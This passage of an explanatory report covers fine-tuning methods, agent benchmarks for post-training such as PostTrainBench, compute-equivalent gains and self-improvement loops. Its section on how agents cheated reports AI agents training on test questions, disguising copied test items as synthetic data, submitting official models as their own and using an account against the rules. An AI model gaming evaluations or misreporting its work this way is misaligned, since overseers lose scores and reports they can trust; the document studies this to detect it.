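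The user still has to choose the examples, and the s1 experiment showed how much that choice can matter. The examples also need to follow the chat model's template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where a question ends and an answer begins. If the training examples use one template and the test uses another, the model may give the right answer in a form that the grading program can't read.

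The user also has to choose a learning rate and decide when to stop training. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. If it is too high, the model loses abilities it already had, and if it is too low, the model barely changes. If training continues for several passes through the same examples, the model may start to memorize them. The usual sign is that the loss on held-out examples rises while the loss on the training examples keeps falling.

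There is no formula for these choices, but a small fine-tuning run takes only minutes or hours, so the user can look at the result, change a setting and try again.

### Low-rank training

Memory is the main practical obstacle to fine-tuning. In a common setup, each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, needs 12 more for a precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 64 gigabytes for a model with 4 billion weights. An H100, a standard GPU for this work, has 80 gigabytes, but the training program also has to store intermediate results for each batch, so the model only just fits.

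Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method from 2021 that avoids most of this cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can add BA to W and get an ordinary model of the original size.

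Only the numbers in A and B need gradients and optimizer records. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. If A and B amount to 1% of a 4-billion-parameter model, training needs the following memory, not counting intermediate results.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 8 GB | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| Everything needed to train | 56 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
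| Total | 64 GB | 8.6 GB | 2.6 GB |

A good gaming computer can therefore train a model that would otherwise nearly fill a data-center GPU. The memory saving is greater for the largest open models. By the same arithmetic, full fine-tuning of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 H100s. Freezing the published weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, and training a correction with 1% as many parameters would take about 25 H100s, plus memory for intermediate results.

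The saving comes with a restriction, because a rank-16 correction can shift a matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions, whatever the input. That is usually plenty for a new format, a house style or a narrow skill, but it is less suitable for a large body of new knowledge. A higher rank loosens the restriction but takes more memory.

### Hosted services

A user who doesn't want to manage GPUs can pay someone else to do it. Snowflake's *Own Your Intelligence*, a guide to the data company's Cortex Training service, shows how little work is left for the user. In its example, an imaginary distributor wants a model to make restocking decisions the way its own planners do. The guide trains Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 200 past decisions and tests it on 20 others. The user's program runs on an ordinary processor and calls four commands, which compute gradients from a batch, update the weights,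 copy the new weights to the machines that generate text, and generate answers. Snowflake runs these commands on eight H200 GPUs and then serves the finished model on four, using 20 to 30 minutes of GPU time in total.

The four commands are also enough for reinforcement learning, since a program can generate attempts, score them, and send back an update. Snowflake was offering the service as a public preview in October 2026. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, announced in November, works similarly. Customers write the training loop and choose supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, while the company runs the infrastructure. The available models include open ones from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, so customers can train models too large for their own machines.

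The provider of a hosted service keeps some control. It decides who may use the service, and it could inspect the training examples, which pass through its computers. On Snowflake, an account needs permission to train a model and separate permission to deploy it. Someone who downloads open weights and runs a library on their own GPUs doesn't need anyone's permission.

### A benchmark for agents that train models

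*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this work alone. Each run gives an agent a base model, a target test, internet access, one H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answers its questions. It can check its progress on the target test any number of times before submitting a trained model for scoring.

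Four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven tests make 28 combinations. Agents may not train on test questions, change the grading program, or substitute a different model for the one they received. Another AI model reads the agent's code afterwards, and if it finds a violation, the run gets the base model's score before fine-tuning.

In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The table gives its average scores over the four base models, in percent. For comparison, it includes the untouched base models, the same models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' own post-trained versions.

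| Test | Untouched | With examples in the prompt | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
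| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives each test i a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (officialᵢ − untouchedᵢ)

An agent earns equal credit on any test for closing an equal share of the gap between the untouched and official models. Going from 7.5% to 23.2% closes 36% of that gap. But the share varies widely by test, from 9% in creative writing to 89% in function calling, which alone accounts for more than a third of the total gain.

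Another quarter of the gain comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25%. Before training, the models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required format. After training they scored 25.5%, so the agent may have taught them little more than to pick one of the options.

The agent's models beat base models prompted with a few examples by 5.1 points on average, but the function-calling test alone added 5.5 points to that average. On the other six tests combined, the agent's models did slightly worse than the prompted base models, despite ten hours of work on an H100. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough. Most of this early gain comes from eliciting abilities the base model already has. The researchers think that getting close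 to the official models will probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

The other leading agents were close behind, with 21.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.4% for GPT-5.2. Scores varied by about 2 points between repeated runs, so the order at the top is uncertain. Progress over a few months is clearer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. A later conference abstract for *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. Some models with good results elsewhere produced no improvement. Models trained by Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, averaged 7.2%, slightly below the same models before training.

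The scaffold made a large difference for some agents. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode and Claude Code. More time helped up to a point. Agents had reached 10 to 12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Many agents stopped long before the time limit, some within two or three hours.

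Trying all 28 combinations cost $600 to $750 in API fees with Opus 4.6 and under $35 with each of several OpenAI models. Renting the GPU cost up to another $30 per run.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes short Python functions from their descriptions.

The agent wrote a list of seven tasks, checked the time and the GPU, and tested the model before fine-tuning on 20 problems, none of which the model solved. The agent then searched the web for a set of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. To keep test questions out of the training data, it added a filter that rejected any example defining a function whose name was on a list of more than 70 from HumanEval.

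The agent's first training run was far too large for its total budget of ten hours. The agent set it to make two passes through 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete and the progress display showed 9 hours still to go. Then the command timed out. A person watching the display would have seen within minutes that the run needed nearly 15 hours.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and made a single pass through them with larger batches. This time the training finished, but the test program couldn't load the resulting model. The agent worked out that the program needed a settings file for image processing, because Gemma 3 also handles images. It downloaded the file from the original model's page, ran the test again, and got 28.7% on 150 problems.

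For its final attempt, the agent made two passes through 30,000 examples. The score rose to 37.3%, and the agent merged the LoRA correction into the weights and submitted the model. The run took 104 turns over 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees.

Training clearly beat prompting here, since Gemma-3-4B solved only 0.5% of HumanEval problems when given examples in its prompt. The agent had the strengths and weaknesses of a capable programmer who is new to model training. It debugged an unfamiliar error without help and took care not to cheat, but it lost more than half its time because it didn't estimate how long a job would take.

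### Where agents beat the official models

In three cases, an agent's model scored higher than the developer's own version.

| Base model | Test | Agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Graduate-level science | 33% | 31% |

The first result is striking, given that the agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had ten GPU-hours and official post-training can take thousands. But the agent only had to produce a model that did well on one test, whereas Google made a general assistant that has to chat, write code, speak many languages and refuse dangerous requests. Nobody checked what the agent's model could still do beyond that test.

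The test is also narrow, because the benchmark uses only the simplest part of BFCL. The model reads a question and a function description, and has to write a single call with exactly the right values. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 1.5%, mostly because they didn't use the right format, which a few hours of fine-tuning can teach. The same agent averaged 0.6% on competition mathematics, where format isn't the main problem.

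The science result is probably due to chance. A 2-point difference is small for a test with 448 questions, especially when the score is the best of many runs.

Another reason for caution about function calling is that the BFCL data on Hugging Face includes a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, and the judge caught it doing so with three of the four base models. Rejected runs get the base model's score, so the run that reached 89% had presumably passed the judge's check.

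Making a general assistant takes much more than the cheap and easy fine-tuning that libraries and hosted services offer, which covers only a small part of what leading companies do after pretraining. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, a judge scores them and the developers train on the results. He thinks complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining did around the start of 2023.

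### How the agents cheated

All the agents showed they knew the rules, and many wrote themselves reminders not to train on test data, but some did it anyway. In one group of newly tested agents, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning test material in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags, eight of them on HumanEval, over its 84 runs.

The methods ranged from crude to careful. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script that supposedly generated synthetic examples, in one case changing only the function names. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples to target those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for HealthBench and produced data to match them.

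Other agents broke different rules. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version instead and admitted this in a comment. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was allowed to use an OpenAI account only for grading. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it must not use the account to generate training data, but at around seven hours, having made little progress, it did. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see.

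They conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the top scorer, Opus 4.6, was also the most frequent offender. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. With so few agents, the pattern could easily be due to how each company trained its model.

The problem continued with newer models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the PostTrainBench team audited its leaderboard again after finding agents that built training data around test questions, distilled other models through their APIs, or submitted official versions of models as their own work. The paper also introduces HackBench, which measures how well language models can find this kind of cheating in complete records of research runs. Every model tested missed some cases, so an automatic judge can't guarantee that the remaining scores are free of cheating.

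Stricter checks also make it risky to compare scores from different versions of the benchmark. A rejected run counts as if the agent had done nothing, so an agent's average can fall when the judge gets stricter, even if the models it trains are as good as before. Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly leads version 1.2 with 43.8%, but that doesn't mean it is almost twice as good at post-training as Opus 4.6 was in March.

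### Why agents stop improving

Every agent in *PostTrainBench* mainly used supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, and always after a round of supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning depended largely on the agent. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning on about two-thirds of its tasks.

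Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied this habit in the records of 1,338 runs. They distinguish an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy is the training algorithm, the source of the data, and the order of the training stages. Execution is everything else, such as settings, formatting and debugging. If V* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) the best score possible with the agent's initial strategy, and V the score it actually gets, then an agent that never changes strategy falls short by

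V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

Suppose the best possible score is 60, the agent's initial strategy could reach at most 45, and the agent gets 40. Executing that strategy better could add up to 5 points, but gaining the other 15 would require a different strategy.

Agents almost never changed strategy from one training run to the next, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 consecutive pairs (2.1%). Even on AIME, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about a tenth of the pairs. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable executors. That seems generous, because only 900 of the agents' 1,338 runs ever started training a model. The runs that did start training usually improved on the base model.

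To find out what was missing, they then had Opus 4.6 train Qwen3-1.7B on four GPUs. One version of the agent got a journal for its experiments, a library of practical advice drawn from popular training software, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested changes.

| | School mathematics | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| Agent alone | 64.7% | 32.0% |
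| Agent with journal, library and evaluator | 77.3% | 62.8% |
| Official version | 88.7% | 66.5% |

The additions brought the small model close to the official version in programming, but they only improved how well the agent carried out its strategy. The agent followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about settings and formatting, but none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The agent wrote a script for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 supervised versions in a row.

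Using more tokens didn't help much either. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer.

A single human instruction to switch strategy had a larger effect. The researchers continued a run twice from the same saved point partway through, with the same time remaining. The agent carried on as it liked the first time, and the second time a person told it once to switch strategy. The run with the instruction did better on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. The agent carried out the new strategy competently and even extended it without further help, but it lacked the judgment to abandon an approach that had stopped working. That judgment is also a large part of what experienced people bring to pretraining.

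The study used Opus 4.6 because, in early trials, the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results or trained on the test data.

### Giving agents a better procedure

Two projects tried to correct these weaknesses by changing the agent's procedure while leaving its model alone. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, concentrated on execution. They had noticed that agents working at a plain command line used the wrong chat template or made errors when packing short examples into long sequences. Their system gives the agent a set of tools and written rules for each stage of the work:

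- **Data.** The agent has to read the test's own code and templates before settling on a format, then check its examples for corruption, duplicates and leaked test questions.
- **Training.** It has to use one library, LlamaFactory, and try a small run before a large one. It can turn to reinforcement learning only if recent results support that.
- **Evaluation.** It has to look at 15 random answers and decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the format.
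- **Planning and records.** It logs every experiment, and sets a goal and a measure of success for the next.

The small trial run would have prevented Opus 4.5's 15-hour job. The table shows the average score on PostTrainBench's tests with and without the procedure. These runs used an H20 rather than the official GPU, so the scores are comparable only with each other.

| Agent | Command line only | With AutoTrainess |
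|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

The weakest agent gained the most from the procedure. To find out which parts mattered, Yu and colleagues removed one at a time and tested the result with Qwen3-4B. The full procedure scored 32.6%, and the plain command line, with no procedure, scored 26.7%. Without the evaluation tools, the score fell to 24.0% and the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Without the training tools, the score fell to 20.2%. Both scores are lower than with no procedure, perhaps because the remaining parts depend on the missing ones or because scores vary a good deal from run to run.

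*TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses how agents choose a training strategy. Its developers condensed more than 300 research papers on training data and training methods into a searchable library. At the start of each run, a planning agent reads the relevant entries and lists strategies that fit the task and the time available. Three other agents then work in a loop. One picks an earlier experiment and proposes a change to it, another writes the code and runs the training, and the third compares the results.

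Each round changes only one component. An ordinary agent might add worked reasoning to its training examples and also start packing them together, see the score rise, and have no idea which change was responsible. If experiment t differs from its parent k in one respect, the effect of that change is simply

Δ = score(t) − score(k)

Chance also affects both scores, so a small difference between them may still be misleading. The system saves its conclusion and the evidence for later rounds to use.

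All four agents ran on GLM-5.2, an open model. The table lists the result alongside the scores PostTrainBench published for general-purpose agents. It also includes Meta-Train, the developers' adaptation of Meta-Harness that searches for training procedures instead of scaffolds.

| System | Model behind the agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base models | | 7.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 19.0% |
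| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7% |
| Meta-Train | GLM-5.2 | 32.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| Official versions | | 51.1% |

Using the same model, TrainExplorer beat Claude Code on all seven tests and by 7.3 points overall, enough to pass GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Function calling, where its score rose from 47.9% to 92.0%, accounted for 45% of the gain, so its lead on the other tests was smaller. On competition mathematics, the models it trained still scored only 11.4%, compared with 29.2% for the official versions.

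TrainExplorer also changed strategy between consecutive runs far more often, 37.5% of the time compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On HumanEval, Claude Code reached its best score after a little over four hours and spent the rest of the time adjusting its mixture of training data, while TrainExplorer went on to try reinforcement learning. TrainExplorer's planning stage and its limit of changing one component at a time both seem to matter. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% when it could change several components at once.

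People supplied the training expertise in both projects. Yu and colleagues wrote their expertise into rules, and TrainExplorer's came from published papers. The agents also had to be quite capable to use that expertise. Yu and colleagues got poor results when they put a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in charge.

These experiments leave some skills largely untested. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that supervised fine-tuning alone does well on existing benchmarks, so agents have little need to build a reinforcement learning system. Their benchmark has six tasks that require one, and the hardest involve a model learning from interaction. The models that agents trained in PostTrainBench were also far smaller than the ones running the agents. An agent that wanted to fine-tune its own model would need access to the weights and many more GPUs, and it would have to avoid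 damaging the general abilities it needs to do the work.

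## How large the gains are and whether they compound

A ten-point gain on a programming test can't be compared directly with a ten-point gain on a law exam, or with the gain from pretraining a better model. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement from training alone.

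### Measuring a gain in training compute

A researcher first measures how well a model trained with compute C performs, with and without the enhancement. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the better result. The gain is then

CEG = C′ / C

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a model of the same family with ten times the training compute scores 60%. With a calculator, the smaller model scores 54%, which is 70% of the way from 40% to 60%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a model without a calculator would need 10^0.7, or about 5, times the smaller model's compute to reach 54%. The calculator therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on this test.

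Published results rarely include such a series of models, so Davidson and colleagues could often give only lower bounds. They gave Toolformer, the early tool-using model, a factor of 20 because it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat OPT, which took about 7 times as much, so the lower bound there is 7.

Most of the methods in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The table gives some of the estimates.

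| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Web browsing | over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | 1 |
| An agent that learns from its mistakes | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 |
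| A trained verifier picks from 100 answers | over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

The last row shows how misleading the unit can be. More pretraining tends to improve a model at almost everything, while an enhancement may help greatly with one kind of task and not at all with another. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, and they have little confidence in any single estimate.

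In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found that OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the prompts, tools and selection of outputs added 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

Both sets of figures are out of date, because current models already learn to reason step by step and call tools during post-training. A developer can't get those gains again.

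### Why the factors do not multiply

These four gains may not multiply, because they come from different tests and each is an improvement over a model that lacked the other three. If they were independent, a system that combined tools, examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier would have a gain of at least 20 × 26 × 9 × 26, or more than 120,000.

Different methods also fix some of the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 40 questions out of 100, 20 of them because of arithmetic slips. A calculator fixes those 20. Majority voting alone would also fix 20, but 15 of them are the same arithmetic slips. Together the two methods fix 25 failures, not the 40 you would get by adding their separate gains.

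In one real case from the 2023 survey, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth a factor of about 5 on science and engineering tests, and adding majority voting raised that only to a little over 6. But on mathematics tests, the same addition raised the lower bound from 67 to 2,000, so applying a fixed discount for overlap wouldn't work either. Some methods reinforce each other. For example, step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, so improving the model can make an old technique more useful. Davidson and colleagues left the combined total as an open question.

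### More capability at the same pretraining loss

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 allow a newer comparison, using pretraining loss instead of compute. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a base model gave to the token that came next. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4's base model had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.91, or 40%.

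Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this number does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan compared the losses with an index that combines many capability tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

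| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their base models predict text almost equally well. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's models show the same effect, but smaller. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

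GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, matching o3's 22-point gain through better pretraining would have required lowering the loss by about 0.06, which is nearly three years of progress at the pace of OpenAI's base models from 2022 through 2025. This estimate is crude because it relies on one pair of models and assumes that their post-training was equally good.

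Epoch AI found a similar contrast on its public version of the index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. But Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months, which makes it hard to credit the faster rise to any one of them. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so models had less opportunity to benefit from extra work at run time.

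The o3 result shows how much post-training can add to a base model of fixed quality, but not that an agent with a fine-tuning library could do the same. OpenAI's researchers produced o3 with the resources of a leading lab, while the best agents on PostTrainBench still fall well short of the official versions of much smaller models.

### How fast pretraining has improved

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better than GPT-4's, nearly three years older. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

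*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

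OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and caught up by applying its accumulated research all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier progress was steadier.

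The broad capability indices show no matching jump in 2026. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A company can therefore raise its scores for years with nearly the same base model, as OpenAI did, and later improve the base model without the scores rising as suddenly.

A system that can't pretrain can't get the 2026 improvement until somebody releases a base model that includes it. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. thezvi accepts the timing but doubts that it proves the lower loss caused the results, since many other things were improving too.

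### Combining scaffold and weight updates

Rewriting a scaffold eventually runs into the limits of a frozen model, and retraining can move those limits. An agent could alternate between the two:

1. The model θₜ writes a better scaffold Σₜ₊₁.
2. With that scaffold, the model solves problems it used to fail, and the system saves the successful attempts.
3. Fine-tuning on those attempts produces a new model θₜ₊₁, much as in self-distillation.
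4. The new model writes the next scaffold.

Gains compound only if the retrained model writes better scaffolds than the old one did. The evidence is mixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improved agents apparently made better edits than the original. But Shah and Kathrotia report that mid-sized models wrote updates about as useful as those from leading models. If that holds generally, retraining an already competent model would do little to improve the next scaffold it writes.

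*SIA*, from May 2026, tested a version of this loop on three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the complete record of each attempt and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the model that does the task. The training uses a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and Sonnet also picks the algorithm. It used PPO on the first task and GRPO on the third. On the second, where most attempts failed, it used a method that gives much more weight to the rare good ones. On all three tasks, Sonnet started by rewriting the scaffold and switched to training the weights when progress stalled.

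| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold | Best scaffold and new weights | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up GPU code (1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from cell data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The GPU task shows the clearest benefit from training. Changes to the scaffold made the code only 1.14 times as fast as at the start, while the retrained model's code was 14 times as fast. On the cell data, the retrained model added two lines that round its estimates to whole numbers no lower than zero, since a cell can't contain a fraction of a molecule. *SIA* presents this as knowledge that the scaffold search never found, but a scaffold could easily have contained the same two lines, so more searching might have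 found them.

In the legal experiment, the model wrote a program that classifies cases, and the reward during training came from running that program on the test cases. The jump from 50.0% to 70.1% may therefore partly reflect fitting to that test. None of the three experiments includes a run with weight updates alone, or one that uses the same computing power for more scaffold changes.

*SIA* also does not complete the loop, because the retrained model never writes a scaffold. Sonnet writes every scaffold, and its weights stay the same. *Evo²* comes closer, because it trains a model on the outcomes of its own scaffold edits.

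*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the first half of the loop, which produces the work that could later become training data. The scaffold is text added to the prompt. It describes a team of agents, what each one does, what information they pass to each other and the order they work in. In each round, the agent completes a task, a judging model compares the result with the previous round's, and another model revises the text using all the verdicts so far.

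This is cheap, because a round needs one new attempt and one comparison per task. A search that compared ten scaffolds with each other would need 10 attempts and 45 comparisons. The method relies on a simple model of preferences:

P(H beats H′) = s(u(H) − u(H′))

Here u is the quality of a scaffold, and s is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. Under this model, any revision that would beat its predecessor more than half the time is a real improvement, although a single verdict can easily be wrong.

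The researchers tested it on 30 machine-learning projects that a language model invented from job advertisements in finance, robotics and drug development. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at its maximum setting. Opus 4.7 overtook its own higher settings after one round, and Opus 4.8 did so after two. Opus 4.8 also cost up to 60% less than it did in ultracode, a built-in setting that can run several agents. Sonnet wrote about the same amount of text in every round, so longer answers don't explain the progress between rounds.

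Winning 20 of 30 means odds of two to one. By the rule from *When Agents Slow Down*, those are also the odds that the better of two independent attempts beats a third. The improved scaffold therefore helped about as much as giving the maximum setting a second try and always keeping the better result. That gain is useful, especially at a lower price, but modest. Some of it may come from pleasing the judges, who used the same six criteria for the feedback and the final comparison. The model stayed frozen, and these experiments didn't test whether training it on the better work would have improved it.

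### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose the first full round of such a loop doubles an agent's capability, measured in some unit that can be multiplied, such as compute-equivalent gain. If each later round yields half the previous logarithmic gain, the factors are 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on. The total approaches

2^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2² = 4

so the agent never becomes more than four times as capable, however long the loop runs. If every round doubles capability again, the total after n rounds is 2ⁿ, and there is no ceiling. More generally, if each logarithmic gain is a fraction q of the one before, the limit is 2^(1/(1 − q)). That is 4 for q = 0.5, 32 for q = 0.8, and 1,024 for q = 0.9, so a small difference in q changes the outcome enormously.

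Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling. If the second round yields half the first round's logarithmic gain, the third round a third of it, the fourth round a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Rounds | Each gain is half the last | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Gains stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 32 |
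| 10 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 1,024 |

After three rounds, the first two patterns look almost the same, and real measurements are much noisier than these figures. An experiment of only a few rounds can show that gains are shrinking, but not where they will stop.

Growth also depends on how long each round takes. If each round raises capability by the same percentage and takes the same time, capability grows exponentially. For the same gains to produce faster than exponential growth, the rounds must get shorter. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into twice the time of the first.

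### What published curves show

Within a single experiment, gains nearly always shrink. *SIA*'s scaffold updates stalled on every task. STaR stops when another round no longer raises accuracy, and all the agents in *When Agents Slow Down* eventually gained less from continuing than from starting over. Lim and colleagues' agent made about 90% of its improvement on school mathematics in the first half of its token budget. If its gains kept shrinking at that rate, an unlimited budget would have added only about 1% to the total improvement.

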